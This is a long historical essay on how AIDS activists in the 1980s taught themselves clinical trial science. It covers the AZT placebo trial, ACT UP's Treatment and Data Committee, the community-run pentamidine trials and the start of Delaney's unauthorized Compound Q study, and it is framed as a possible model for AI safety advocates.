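# How AIDS activists taught themselves clinical trial science and won scientists' credibility

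## AIDS, drug trials and the patients' stake in them, 1981–1987

AIDS treatment activists, many of them gay men in American cities, set out in the 1980s to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. The best known belonged to the Treatment and Data Committee of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, a protest group that began in New York in March 1987. Most had no scientific training. Between 1987 and the mid-1990s they learned enough statistics, trial design and immunology to argue with AIDS researchers, and some of those researchers began to listen and changed how they ran their trials. AI safety advocates campaign for measures against severe harm from advanced AI, and this history raises the question of whether those without technical training could follow the activists' example, and whether they need to.

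The quarrel began over access to drugs. Until 1987, almost the only legal way for an American to get a drug that might work against AIDS was to join a clinical trial of it.

### The disease

The first official report of the epidemic, the CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), described five young gay men in Los Angeles with a rare lung infection, two of whom had died. Brenda Lein, who curated an online exhibition on AIDS treatment for San Francisco's GLBT Historical Society, counts 337 American diagnoses and 130 deaths by the end of that year. By 1985, when a blood test for the virus became available, about 10,000 Americans had died.

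HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, infects and destroys helper T cells, the white blood cells that activate other immune cells. The American Association of Immunologists' *HIV & AIDS* explains that as these cells disappear, the body loses its defense against infections and cancers that a healthy immune system would stop. Doctors call such infections opportunistic, and in the 1980s the deadliest was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Doctors usually measure the damage by the CD4 count, the number of helper T cells in a cubic millimeter of blood. A healthy person has between 500 and 1,600, according to *Other HIV FAQs*, a page from the US government health institute NICHD. Today a count below 200 means AIDS.

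The decline takes years. This had some political importance, because a man who tested positive at thirty could expect a period of ordinary health in which to read, travel and protest.

Before scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s, doctors could only treat patients' infections one after another. Identifying it gave them a target for drugs. HIV carries its genes as RNA and must copy them into DNA, using an enzyme called reverse transcriptase, before it can take over a cell. A drug that blocked the enzyme would not change cells that were already infected, but in theory it would stop the virus from infecting new ones.

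### How a drug reached the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) traces how it got that power. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed 107 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe. In 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe, Congress also required them to prove it was effective, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled studies". A company with a promising AIDS drug therefore could not sell it based only on laboratory results and doctors' impressions, however desperate patients were.

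Researchers gather the evidence in three phases, each under a protocol, the written plan that sets who may enter, what they receive and what the researchers will measure. The FDA's *Step 3*, a present-day guide, gives the usual sizes. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients for side effects and signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. In the 1980s a drug typically took six to eight years to complete the whole process.

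The later phases usually use randomized controlled trials, in which chance assigns each patient either to the drug or to a comparison group, so that the groups should differ in nothing else that matters. The comparison group may get a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, because a patient who believes in a treatment may eat and feel better for that reason alone. The researchers then compare the groups on an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, such as death or a new infection. By convention, they accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

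Douglas Richman, an AIDS researcher in San Diego, defended placebo trials by citing three treatments for other viral diseases, among them steroids for chronic hepatitis B. Doctors had believed in each treatment until placebo trials found that it did more harm than the placebo. Suramin, an old drug for parasites, also looked promising at first. In 1984 government scientists reported that it stopped HIV in the test tube, but in patients it seems to have caused several cases of adrenal failure and may have hastened some deaths.

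Most public money for AIDS drug trials came through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which the immunologist Anthony Fauci directed. NIAID had never organized trials on this scale. Its first network of research centers was supposed to have 1,000 patients in trials by the start of 1987 but had 350 that April. Later that year Fauci replaced it with the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of researchers and trial sites, and hired cancer-trial specialists to help run it.

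### The first AZT trial

The first AIDS drug to be approved was tested in a drug company's trial and had begun as a failed cancer treatment. Jerome Horwitz, a researcher in Michigan, made azidothymidine (AZT) in the early 1960s and found that it did nothing for mice with leukemia. AZT resembles a building block of DNA. When HIV's reverse transcriptase adds it to a growing DNA chain, no further block can attach, and copying stops. In February 1985 Hiroaki Mitsuya, at the National Cancer Institute, found that AZT worked against HIV in the laboratory. A six-week Phase 1 trial in nineteen patients followed, and Mitsuya reported that the virus had stopped replicating in fifteen of them.

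Burroughs Wellcome, the company that owned AZT, then paid for a double-blind Phase 2 trial at several universities. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports the results. The researchers enrolled 282 people who either had AIDS and had survived *Pneumocystis* pneumonia or had advanced AIDS-related complex, a condition short of full AIDS. They randomly assigned 145 people to AZT, at 250 milligrams every four hours, and 137 to placebo, for a planned 24 weeks.

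The AZT trial ended early, in September 1986, when its safety board, which reviewed results while the trial ran, concluded that keeping anyone on placebo would be unethical. Nineteen people in the placebo group had died, about one in seven, compared with one person on AZT. New opportunistic infections had developed in 45 people on placebo and 24 on AZT.

The board seems to have had little choice, but stopping early meant that only 27 of the 282 patients completed the 24 weeks. Among patients with AIDS, CD4 counts rose on AZT but were back at their starting level after twelve weeks. About a quarter of AZT recipients developed severe anemia, and 21 percent needed blood transfusions. Itzhak Brook, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee, cast its only vote against approval because nobody knew the drug's long-term effects. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987 without a Phase 3 trial, and Burroughs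 Wellcome set a price of at least $8,000 a year.

Brook's worry was sound. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* points out in retrospect that the trial was too short to show that HIV soon became resistant to AZT taken alone, after which most patients fell ill again. People with HIV had to make decisions about the years ahead using results that covered only months.

### Patient or research subject

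Some participants had pooled their pills so that everyone in the pool would get at least some AZT. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and tasted the contents, which were bitter if they were AZT and sweet if they were placebo. David Barry, the research director at Burroughs Wellcome, complained that no subject had ever opened a capsule in one of the company's placebo trials, and told the company's chemists to make the placebo bitter too. Patients in Miami and San Francisco then reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

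If two friends in opposite groups split their pills, each takes half a dose, the groups become more alike, and the researchers need more time, and more deaths, to see a difference. The researchers said their blood tests had found the drug in few placebo patients. And if AZT worked at all, sharing would have narrowed the gap in deaths, but the gap was still wide.

Broken blinding could also have widened the gap in deaths between the two groups. The companion paper on side effects, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), records that most people on AZT developed enlarged red blood cells within weeks, so a doctor who saw the blood results could have guessed who was on the drug and, perhaps without meaning to, treated the two groups differently. An AIDS physician writing later in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, was puzzled that so many people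 on placebo had died. The physician argued that their own patients who resembled the participants would probably all have lived past the date the placebo group ended. One doctor's experience, with no comparison group, cannot overturn a randomized result, but it does suggest that survival in those months depended a good deal on who treated the patient's pneumonia.

The opened capsules reflected a disagreement between researchers and patients about what a trial was for. Researchers saw it as an experiment, in which being a subject was different from being a patient. For people with AIDS, it was a way to get a drug with some scientific promise when pharmacies had none. Experimental cancer treatments drew similar demand. When the National Cancer Institute announced a small study of a new treatment in December 1985, two thousand people telephoned within two days to ask how to get in. But cancer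 specialists had long enrolled their own patients in trials and had at least thought about the conflict between their duties to patients and to research. Researchers in infectious disease had seldom dealt with dying people who would take large risks for a slim chance of benefit.

The design of the AZT trial was grim for patients. Participants could not take other medicines, because those could distort the comparison, and the trial could succeed only if enough people on placebo died or fell ill. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, told a New York demonstration in the summer of 1986 that the trial was "an insult to morality". She wanted to compare people on the drug with the records of similar patients from earlier years, or with their own records from before they joined, as cancer researchers had sometimes done.

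Richman seems to have been right that a placebo group was needed to learn whether AZT worked, though this did not help the patients who got the placebo. AZT made no difference to infections for the first six weeks, and it took longer still to affect deaths. Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen a toxic drug and patients who kept getting sick, and would probably have abandoned it. Comparisons with old records are also unreliable if survival varies as much with the doctor as the *POZ* physician's experience implies.

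Ethicists held that a doctor may assign patients to treatments by chance only while genuinely unsure which is better, a state they call equipoise. But people can look at the same evidence and stop being unsure at different times. In May 1986 John James, a former computer programmer in San Francisco, told readers of his newsletter, *AIDS Treatment News*, that AZT was already known to be effective and was probably safe. The published evidence was the six-week trial in nineteen people. James also calculated that because deaths from AIDS were doubling every year, the latest two years accounted for three-quarters of all deaths so far (a half plus a quarter). A two-year wait between knowing that a drug worked and selling it would therefore take in three-quarters of all the deaths up to that point. His arithmetic was correct, but the assumption that AZT would keep people alive proved wrong, which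 neither James nor the researchers could have known in 1986.

Some people with AIDS sought out experimental drugs themselves rather than wait for either side. From 1985, couriers carried the antiviral ribavirin past US customs from Mexican border towns, where it cost two dollars a box. Rock Hudson and other Americans who could afford it went to Paris for another experimental drug, HPA-23, which French doctors had to stop giving to some patients because it damaged the blood and liver. Buyers' clubs, which imported and sold unapproved treatments, grew out of this traffic. Lein concedes that most of what they sold failed to halt the disease.

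### What the activists could build on

People with AIDS were better placed to organize than most groups of patients. When the epidemic began, gay men and lesbians in the big cities already had newspapers, political clubs and fundraising experience. They had also challenged medical authority successfully in the 1970s, when they got homosexuality removed from the official list of psychiatric illnesses. By early 1982 they had founded Gay Men's Health Crisis in New York and the group that became the San Francisco AIDS Foundation. Middle-class white men dominated many of these circles and brought money and connections. The circles also included doctors, nurses and scientists who could explain the science.

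Many of the women who joined came from the feminist health movement of the 1970s, which had set up its own clinics and taught patients to question what doctors told them. Neither tradition had dealt much with the methods of medical research.

People with AIDS also began to speak for themselves. In June 1983 about a dozen gay men with the disease met at a health conference in Denver and, as the People with AIDS advisory committee, wrote *The Denver Principles* (1983). They condemned the word "victims", which they said implied defeat, and accepted "patients" only occasionally. Two of their demands bear directly on what came later: the right to refuse to take part in research without losing their treatment, and a place in every AIDS forum "with equal credibility as other participants".

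Some patients and their partners were already learning the science at the bedside. The writer Paul Monette, who had never got better than a C in a science course, questioned his dying lover's doctors until he could follow their talk. A New York doctor recalled that a young man, offered a drip in his chest, replied in correct anatomical terms that he didn't want a perfusion in his subclavian artery.

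Two Bay Area projects turned this kind of private study into something others could use. Martin Delaney, a business consultant, had once joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers judged the drug too toxic and ended the trial. Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage, and that patients should have been allowed to make that choice themselves. In 1985 he and Joe Brewer founded Project Inform, at first to track what happened to people who were already taking unapproved drugs. James started *AIDS Treatment News* the next year, and within twelve months it had a circulation of 3,500 that included doctors as well as patients. He scolded AIDS organizations for leaving treatment to the experts. He thought researchers depended too much on their funders to speak freely, though he did not consider them wicked or incompetent,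 and he believed non-scientists could "fairly easily grasp" the issues.

In New York, the anger led to the founding of ACT UP. On March 10, 1987, the playwright Larry Kramer spoke at the Lesbian and Gay Community Services Center in Greenwich Village. PBS's *AIDS and ACT UP* recounts that he asked one side of the audience to stand and told them, "you could be dead in less than five years". Two days later, some 300 people came to ACT UP's first meeting. According to the NYC LGBTQ Historic Sites Project's *ACT UP Demonstration at the New York Stock Exchange*, about 250 of them disrupted the morning rush hour on Wall Street on March 24 and hung an effigy of the FDA commissioner, and police arrested seventeen.

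The Global Nonviolent Action Database reproduces the protesters' seven demands. The first was that the FDA immediately release drugs that might save lives, and it listed eight. The second was the "immediate abolishment of cruel double-blind studies". These two demands were hard to reconcile, since without some controlled comparison nobody could have told which of the eight drugs deserved release. The FDA approved one of them, ddC, in 1992, though Lein ranks it among the least effective drugs against HIV. Another was AL 721, an egg-based compound that people with AIDS also tried through the underground. Studies never showed that it worked.

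## How the Treatment and Data Committee taught itself, 1987–1989

Iris Long was one of the few ACT UP members who could have judged that list of eight drugs. She was a retired chemist from Queens who had worked in pharmaceuticals for twenty years, and she joined in 1987. Fight Back's *Iris Long*, a biographical note written for a re-enactment of one ACT UP meeting, records that in the 1960s she researched nucleosides, the family of compounds that includes AZT, as cancer drugs. AZT was first given to a person with AIDS two decades later. Long was in her fifties, straight and married, and had known no gay people before she came to ACT UP.

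Long died in April 2026. POZ's *RIP Iris Long, Lifesaving HIV Treatment Activist Ally* reprints a tribute from Peter Staley, a former bond trader who became one of ACT UP's best-known members. He wrote that without her there would have been no Treatment and Data Committee. Gay City News quotes Fauci, who remembered her telling the activists that if they wanted to deal with scientists, "you're going to have to understand the science". Other members' recollections of the first months support Staley's claim.

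### Long's study group

Jim Eigo was a playwright and fiction writer with no background in science. In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jim Eigo* (2004), he describes going to the Community Services Center in November 1987 for a forum on sodomy law and walking into an ACT UP meeting by mistake. Long took the microphone and proposed a group to study how the FDA approved drugs, which drugs were on the way and what was holding them up. Eigo found the speech "something of a jumble", and the audience seems to have paid little attention. Then Vito Russo, a film historian, grabbed the microphone and said this work was the most likely to help the most people quickly. Only two or three others came to Eigo's first session with Long the following week, and two of them shouted at each other throughout.

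Within a few weeks about five people were working with her. Eigo spent the days around Christmas learning the steps of drug approval and the network of teaching hospitals where NIAID ran its trials, five of which were in New York. AZT was the only approved drug and only a few others were in development, so a newcomer could learn almost the whole field quickly.

Eigo learned "the maze of drug approval" and the rivalries between government agencies, but he never claimed to have mastered the science. Fight Back's *Jim Eigo* describes him as the group's main writer and speaker, alongside Long, who was knowledgeable but not a strong public speaker.

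The documents came from David Kirschenbaum. United in Anger, a study guide to a documentary about ACT UP, names him and Long as the committee's founders. From July 1987 he ran what Eigo calls a one-man operation, requesting records from the National Institutes of Health (NIAID's parent agency) and other bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. If officials withheld records, he used the name of his friend David Barr, a lawyer, and Eigo doesn't think the group ever had to sue. Boxes arrived every week. The Act covers federal agencies, so it was more useful for NIAID's trials than for a drug company's. A list of activists' papers at The LGBT Community Center gives some idea of what people were collecting in 1987. It includes folders of consent forms from NIAID's first trial centers, protocols of AIDS trials, and Long's material on the centers, in a folder labeled "Iris the Anylist".

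Eigo recalls that sympathetic government employees, some of them secretly gay, also helped the group by passing it material. One was a senior biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute who was dying of AIDS.

Mark Harrington, who became the committee's unofficial leader, had studied German critical theory at Harvard and waited tables in a coffeehouse. He was writing scripts for a film company when he found ACT UP. His father had subscribed to *Scientific American*, and Harrington thought that reading it as a boy had kept him from being intimidated by science. One night he stayed up and listed all the words he would need to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which ACT UP distributed to its members. According to *Harvard Magazine*, he wrote it within six months of joining.

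Members disagree about when the committee began. Eigo says the group was calling itself Treatment and Data by February 1988, with "treatment" referring to Long's study group and "data" to Kirschenbaum's boxes. In *Talk About a Revolution*, a 1998 speech, Harrington dates it to after October 1988. Both may be right, since Eigo also says that the study group first became a subcommittee of ACT UP's Issues Committee and later split off. The committee grew over time. The re-enactment's list for March 1989 has twenty names. In Movement Research (1990), Eigo counted forty members, and he later remembered as many as sixty people at a meeting, some of whom never attended ACT UP's general meetings.

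### Starting from the protocol

Treatment activists often began with the protocol of a trial that researchers were asking patients to join, and looked up whatever they didn't understand. From there they worked back to how the drug acted, then to the virus and the immune system, and to the companies and committees that made the rules. Medical students learn the biology first and may not read a trial protocol for years. G'dali Braverman, one of the activists, called their own approach "ass-backwards". It suited people short of time, because nearly everything they looked up was relevant to a decision that somebody had to make soon.

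A reader could learn a lot of biology by asking the reasons for each rule in a single protocol, such as the one for the placebo trial of AZT that Burroughs Wellcome paid for. Patients had to take the drug every four hours, day and night, because the body clears half of a dose from the blood in about an hour. The level has to stay up because AZT does nothing to cells that are already infected, so the virus can start to spread again whenever the drug runs low. Patients would therefore have to take it indefinitely, which made Brook's worry about its long-term effects a serious one. Asking why the trial required regular blood tests would lead a reader to the bone marrow, which constantly copies DNA to make new blood cells. A drug that interferes with copying DNA might well harm the marrow, which would explain the severe anemia in the trial.

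The entry criteria, the rules that decide who may join, were chosen partly for statistical reasons, though they look like a medical description. Participants with AIDS had to have survived *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. People who have had this pneumonia once are likely to get it again, and researchers need patients who will fall ill within 24 weeks if they want to see a difference in infections and deaths in that time.

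A reader with AIDS would probably have paused at the ban on other medicines, because it meant going without drugs to prevent a second attack of pneumonia. Long discussed the same infection in a report to ACT UP on March 13, 1989. According to Fight Back, she said that doctors had known since 1986 that inhaled pentamidine was the best way to prevent it, that the FDA had been slow to act, and that a placebo trial was no longer ethical. She added that New York's Medicaid program, which pays for poor people's care, now covered the drug but wasn't publicizing this, so members should tell their friends and ask their doctors.

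The researchers worried that other medicines would distort the comparison, but a reader who understood randomization could answer that it would still be fair if everyone in both groups took pentamidine. With fewer cases of pneumonia to count, though, the researchers would need more patients or a longer trial to see whether AZT worked. It also matters how well doctors "knew" that pentamidine prevented pneumonia, and Richman's three discredited treatments are a reason not to rely on that kind of knowledge.

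Finally, the reader would need to find out who could change the rule. For this trial, Burroughs Wellcome could change it, within the limits of what the FDA would accept as evidence. For most publicly funded trials after 1987, the ACTG's researchers could. Eigo could answer that question from his reading on the bureaucracy, but Long's knowledge of chemistry would not have been enough.

The reading was slow at first. Brenda Lein went to her first meeting of the Treatment Issues Committee of ACT UP in San Francisco and thought the members were speaking Greek. One of them, Hank Wilson, handed her a roughly foot-high stack of papers on GM-CSF, a protein that prompts the bone marrow to make white blood cells. By her own account, she didn't understand a word. After reading the stack about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture, like surfing, and that "you just have to understand the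 lingo". We can't tell from Lein's experience how many others would have got through, because people who gave up have left no accounts.

Members also learned by explaining things to others. Eigo and Long sent paper after paper to ACT UP's Monday meetings, where a few hundred people who hadn't read the records decided whether to act on them. Eigo thinks this taught the group to be concrete and to reduce each subject to a few points. ACT UP held teach-ins as well. By June 1989, when the international AIDS conference met in Montreal, the treatment activists knew enough to spend eight days going to the talks and questioning the speakers. The only picture of himself from those years that Eigo likes shows him there, cross-examining a scientist about delays in testing the antiviral drug ddI.

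### What they wrote for other people

The activists also used what they learned to help patients directly. The AIDS Treatment Registry, which grew out of ACT UP, listed all the New York trials open to people with HIV or one of the infections that came with it. By early 1989 the registry was taking up all of Long's time. It also published a booklet for people considering volunteering, *Deciding to Enter an AIDS/HIV Drug Trial*. NIAID had been struggling to fill its trials, so a public list could help researchers as much as patients.

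The "FDA Action Handbook" of September 1988, more than forty pages long, was written for a different audience, the people about to demonstrate at the FDA's headquarters that October. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) describes it as a guide to the relevant laws, the routes to approval and technical terms such as the IND, the application a company makes to the FDA before testing a new drug in people. The organizers wanted ordinary picketers, as well as the leaders, to be able to explain what was wrong with the process and what ACT UP would replace it with.

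The change in ACT UP's demands since the Wall Street protest roughly shows what it had learned. In March 1987 it had wanted to abolish double-blind studies. In October 1988 it still opposed placebos, but it proposed testing each new drug against an existing treatment or another experimental one. That would keep a controlled comparison, which its first demands would have eliminated. ACT UP also denied that it wanted the FDA to release drugs without evidence of safety and efficacy, saying it was "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker".

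The new position also had problems. A trial that compares two experimental drugs may show which is better, but not whether either is better than nothing, and many AIDS-related infections had no established treatment to use as the comparison. ACT UP also wanted faster approval for drugs that were proven safe and "theoretically effective", in WETA's paraphrase. AL 721, the egg-based compound from the 1987 list, might have met that standard.

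In San Francisco, Project Inform was teaching its readers to be harder to convince. In October 1987 its newsletter, *PI Perspectives*, asked how a person with HIV could choose a treatment sensibly before the science was settled. It told readers not to put much faith in personal testimonials and gave them a list of things to ask about any study:

- Is there formal research on the treatment at all?
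- Who did it, and what is their reputation and that of their institution?
- Where did it appear? The newsletter recommended major journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *Science*.
- Does the report contradict itself or mislead?
- What controls did the researchers use, and how many people did they study?
- Is there a plausible theory of how the drug stops the virus, and how did the researchers measure that it had? Virus cultures, the newsletter warned, were "notoriously inconsistent".

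The six-week AZT trial that John James had relied on in 1986 does well on some of these questions and badly on others. It came from the National Cancer Institute and appeared in *The Lancet*, and there was a good theory of how AZT worked. But it had no control group and very few patients, and Mitsuya's report that the virus had stopped replicating in most of them depended on the kind of measurement that Project Inform distrusted. A reader who used the list would have called AZT promising and waited for more evidence. That judgment was about right, although a patient with months to live might reasonably have decided not to wait.

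Project Inform had begun by tracking unapproved drugs, but its list was surprisingly conventional. Most doctors would ask the same questions of a journal article. The list didn't allow for good studies that might not get into a famous journal, or useful ideas that might come from someone without a reputation, which was odd for an organization that a business consultant had co-founded. Project Inform said it differed from the scientific establishment mainly over the pace of research and how much certainty patients should have to wait for. This disagreement was easier to argue about because both sides accepted the same tests of evidence.

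### Who could do this

According to Fight Back, almost none of the committee's members had medical or scientific training, but many came to know as much about AIDS medicine as career scientists and doctors. The second claim is probably too strong for research in general, but it is more believable for the drugs then being tested. At first, perhaps three doctors in the New York metropolitan area would even acknowledge the director of a buyers' club there, a trained opera singer. By 1988 the director was taking about ten calls a day from doctors who wanted advice.

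People with scientific training were still important to how the others learned. New York had Long, and San Francisco had Andy Zysman, an emergency physician who worked on AIDS-related cancers. Members could ask someone like this which paper to read first, or check whether they had understood it, so Eigo and Harrington were "self-taught" only if the term allows for such help. It's hard to say how far a group would have got without it.

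Eigo called the novices "displaced intellectuals from other fields", mostly the arts and humanities. They had no background in statistics or chemistry, but they were used to reading difficult texts, writing quickly and speaking in public. Eigo described the ACT UP that Long joined as "a bunch of mostly white gay guys", though judging by first names, five of the twenty committee members listed in March 1989 were women.

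Confidence mattered too. In *From Therapeutic Utopianism to Pragmatic Praxis*, Harrington traced treatment activism partly to the "innate sense of entitlement to certain rights" that middle-class gay men had felt before AIDS. People are more likely to write to officials if they expect an answer. But not all members had that background. Eigo's father was a letter carrier, and his mother had worked as a drugstore cashier. When his interviewer, the writer Sarah Schulman, suggested that later members from Ivy League schools had supplanted people like him and Long, he said he hadn't thought about it in terms of class, then agreed there had been a difference.

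The work also took so much time that for four years AIDS activism was virtually all that Eigo did. Many of the committee's core members had HIV, which gave them a reason to keep reading that few other amateurs have, but meant that the committee could lose them at any time. In 1998 Harrington called treatment activism "elitist and demanding", and said that even after activists had won places on the ACTG's committees, neither they nor the NIH did enough to train new activists.

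## Trials run by patients and community doctors, 1987–1990

While the Treatment and Data Committee learned about trials mainly by reading other people's protocols, some people with AIDS and their doctors wrote their own protocols and ran the trials. Two of these trials helped win approval for a drug that prevented *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Another, an unauthorized test of a Chinese drug called Compound Q, harmed several participants and couldn't show whether the drug worked.

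### Doctors in San Francisco, patients in New York

San Francisco's County Community Consortium began in 1985 as a monthly meeting where researchers from San Francisco General Hospital told local doctors about their work. Donald Abrams, who ran it, recalls in amfAR's *Donald I. Abrams, M.D.* that within a year the doctors said they could do research in their own offices. Abrams agreed because he thought so little was known about AIDS that everything anyone did was "essentially research" and ought to be done under controlled conditions. The doctors would give out the study drug and record the results during ordinary appointments. If patients left the study, their doctors would still know what happened to them. Losing track of these patients can make a drug look better than it is, because people often leave a trial when they are doing badly.

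Patients had more say in New York. The PWA Coalition, a group run by people with AIDS, launched the Community Research Initiative (CRI) in May 1987. Its medical director was Joseph Sonnabend, a microbiologist who had treated gay men in Greenwich Village since 1978. His patient Michael Callen, who had helped write the Denver Principles, sat on the board. Thomas Hannan, the administrative director, also had AIDS.

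Hannan described the organization at a hearing in February 1988, and his testimony appears in the Presidential Commission on the HIV Epidemic's *Research Hearings* (1988). About eighty private doctors had agreed to enroll their patients. Researchers from New York hospitals sat on a committee that proposed and reviewed studies. Each study also needed approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that the law requires for research on people. CRI's board had seven doctors, two law professors, religious leaders and people with AIDS.

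The board changed some of the trials it reviewed. Carol Levine, one of its members, testified that the patients had made it more sensitive to the burdens of research, and that it had sometimes reduced the number of tests. When DuPont proposed a trial of the drug Ampligen that excluded women and people who injected drugs, the board insisted on a larger trial that included them, and DuPont agreed despite the extra cost.

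Burton Lee, a cancer doctor on the commission, called including active drug users "a bad mistake" and said they were so unreliable that no cancer trial would take them. Levine replied that the board let researchers turn away anyone who couldn't follow the protocol, but required them to judge each person individually. Another commissioner, John Creedon, suggested reporting the results both with and without the drug users to show whether their data had changed the answer. But the Ampligen trial was to have only fifty participants, and Lee reasonably objected that splitting up so small a study would leave little to analyze.

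Not all the patients who ran CRI had become experts in trial design. Hannan told the commissioners that he was not a scientist and didn't know in detail how to conduct research properly, and that CRI was looking for a better-qualified administrator to replace him. But patients did know how other patients behaved. Sonnabend testified that people in hospital trials often took other drugs and hid it, because admitting it would have kept them out. CRI preferred to allow most of these drugs and record their use. It also let people in its other trials take something to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Sonnabend accepted that this made the trials harder to design, because they could no longer use that pneumonia as an endpoint.

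The closeness between doctors and patients also had a drawback. Merton, a member of CRI's review board, wrote in *Community-Based AIDS Research* (1990) that the investigators were often primary care doctors who were close to their patients, and that most were not trained as researchers. A doctor in that position may find it hard to let chance decide a friend's treatment, or to judge the result neutrally.

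### Aerosolized pentamidine

CRI became known for its trial of a drug to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. According to Sonnabend's *The long road to PCP prophylaxis in AIDS. An early history* (2009), doctors already had a way to prevent it. In 1977 Walter Hughes had shown that Bactrim, a cheap combination of two drugs, protected children with leukemia. Among people with AIDS who survived one attack, at least 60 percent had another within a year, so it was easy to tell who needed protection. Sonnabend prescribed Bactrim routinely. But people with AIDS were more likely than others to react to it with fevers and rashes, and nobody had yet run a trial of it in them.

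Pentamidine, an older treatment for the same pneumonia, was toxic when injected. Researchers hoped patients could avoid the toxicity by inhaling the drug as a mist, which would deliver it straight to the lungs. In February 1987, the researchers in NIAID's trial program rated a study of inhaled pentamidine a high priority, but they then spent more than a year rewriting protocols and negotiating with Lyphomed, the manufacturer, and began recruiting patients only in June 1988.

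In May 1987, Callen and several other activists met with Fauci and asked him to issue interim guidelines urging doctors to give preventive drugs to high-risk patients. Fauci refused because there were no data from trials in people with AIDS. Callen returned to New York and told CRI's board, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

Callen later calculated from official figures that 16,929 Americans had died of the pneumonia between that meeting and February 1989, and he called those deaths unnecessary. Guidelines would not have prevented all of them, because some people fell ill before anyone knew they were at risk and others couldn't tolerate the drugs. Sonnabend himself says that, without a treatment for HIV, prevention would have extended lives rather than saved them.

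Still, the lack of data can't explain the whole delay. In February 1988, researchers in Miami published a trial of Bactrim in sixty people who had AIDS and Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer. *NIH Aerosol Pentamidine Clinical Study*, an item in the drug-industry newsletter The Pink Sheet, reports that none of the thirty people on Bactrim got the pneumonia, while sixteen of the thirty untreated people did. Only five people had to stop taking the drug because of side effects. Federal guidelines did not follow until June 1989, sixteen months later.

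By then the community groups had run their own trials of pentamidine. NIAID refused to fund the San Francisco study, so Lyphomed and the University of California paid for it. Sixty-nine doctors enrolled more than 400 patients and randomly assigned them to doses of 30, 150 or 300 milligrams. Nobody received a placebo. In New York, CRI gave 200 people either 100 or 150 milligrams a week for a year, and Lyphomed paid just under $400,000 for the trial. Sonnabend wrote the protocol, and CRI sent it to the FDA for approval.

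Leoung and colleagues published the San Francisco results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After eighteen months, they had counted 8 cases of the pneumonia among people on the highest dose and 22 among those on the lowest, with the middle dose in between. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand.

This design could show that the drug worked without giving anyone a placebo. If pentamidine did nothing, the three groups should have fallen ill at about the same rate. If the rates had been equal, though, the researchers could not have told whether every dose worked or none did. The trial also couldn't show how many people would have fallen ill without treatment. Some participants still fared worse than others, because those on 30 milligrams got more pneumonia. But doctors could truthfully tell all the participants at the start that they would get the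 drug.

The two doses CRI compared were so similar that its trial was unlikely to show a difference between them. Sonnabend says the evidence that the drug worked came from San Francisco and the evidence that it was safe came from New York. The doctors' group in San Francisco therefore answered the harder question, but CRI, the patients' group, had to pass the same scrutiny. FDA officials visited CRI's offices and reviewed its methods and paperwork before accepting its data. Bernard Bihari, a doctor on the board, said that doing "good science" had allowed CRI to establish its credibility.

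Sonnabend had told the presidential commission that he did not believe HIV caused AIDS. He was wrong, but the pentamidine trial did not depend on what caused AIDS, because it tested whether a drug prevented a lung infection in patients whose immune systems were already damaged.

In February 1989 the FDA let Lyphomed distribute pentamidine before formal approval, using the dose from the San Francisco trial. Full approval came on June 15, the first time the FDA had approved a drug with trial data from community research alone. The Pink Sheet adds that Lyphomed's application also contained a NIAID-supported population study. That study helped determine who should take the drug: people who had already had the pneumonia, or whose CD4 count was 200 or below.

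Bactrim turned out to be better than inhaled pentamidine at preventing the pneumonia, although Iris Long had told ACT UP in March that inhaled pentamidine was the best option. Inhaling pentamidine could also spread tuberculosis to other people in the room, and it left patients vulnerable to *Pneumocystis* infections outside the lungs. Neither community trial had a Bactrim group, so neither could have shown that Bactrim was better. The ACTG compared the two drugs directly at 23 sites and published the results as *A controlled trial of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or aerosolized pentamidine* (1992).

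In 2009, Sonnabend called the pentamidine effort "an expensive distraction" and thought people had pursued it because federal officials had discouraged interest in Bactrim. Money probably mattered too. Lyphomed expected to charge nearly $1,200 a year for pentamidine and had good reason to pay for trials of it. Bactrim was a cheap generic, and no company stood to gain much by proving it was better.

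### Compound Q

Project Inform took a much less cautious approach. Compound Q, or trichosanthin, is a protein from the root of a Chinese cucumber, and doctors in China used it to induce abortions and treat some cancers. *SF Physicians Test 'Compound Q'* (Grahl, 1989) reports that Michael McGrath, a researcher at San Francisco General, had found that it selectively killed HIV-infected macrophages, a type of immune cell, in the laboratory. Paul Volberding started an official trial at the hospital in May 1989, planning to begin with very low doses and raise them gradually over at least eighteen months.

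Martin Delaney thought the official trial of Compound Q was too small and its doses too low. People with AIDS were already importing the drug, and he argued that a supervised study was safer than leaving them to experiment alone. Frontline's *The Trial of Compound Q*, the transcript of a film broadcast in January 1990, follows his study from the inside. On May 23 Delaney handed the drug to patients outside a doctor's office because the law barred the doctor from supplying it. He had not sent the protocol to the FDA, and no conventional review board had approved it.

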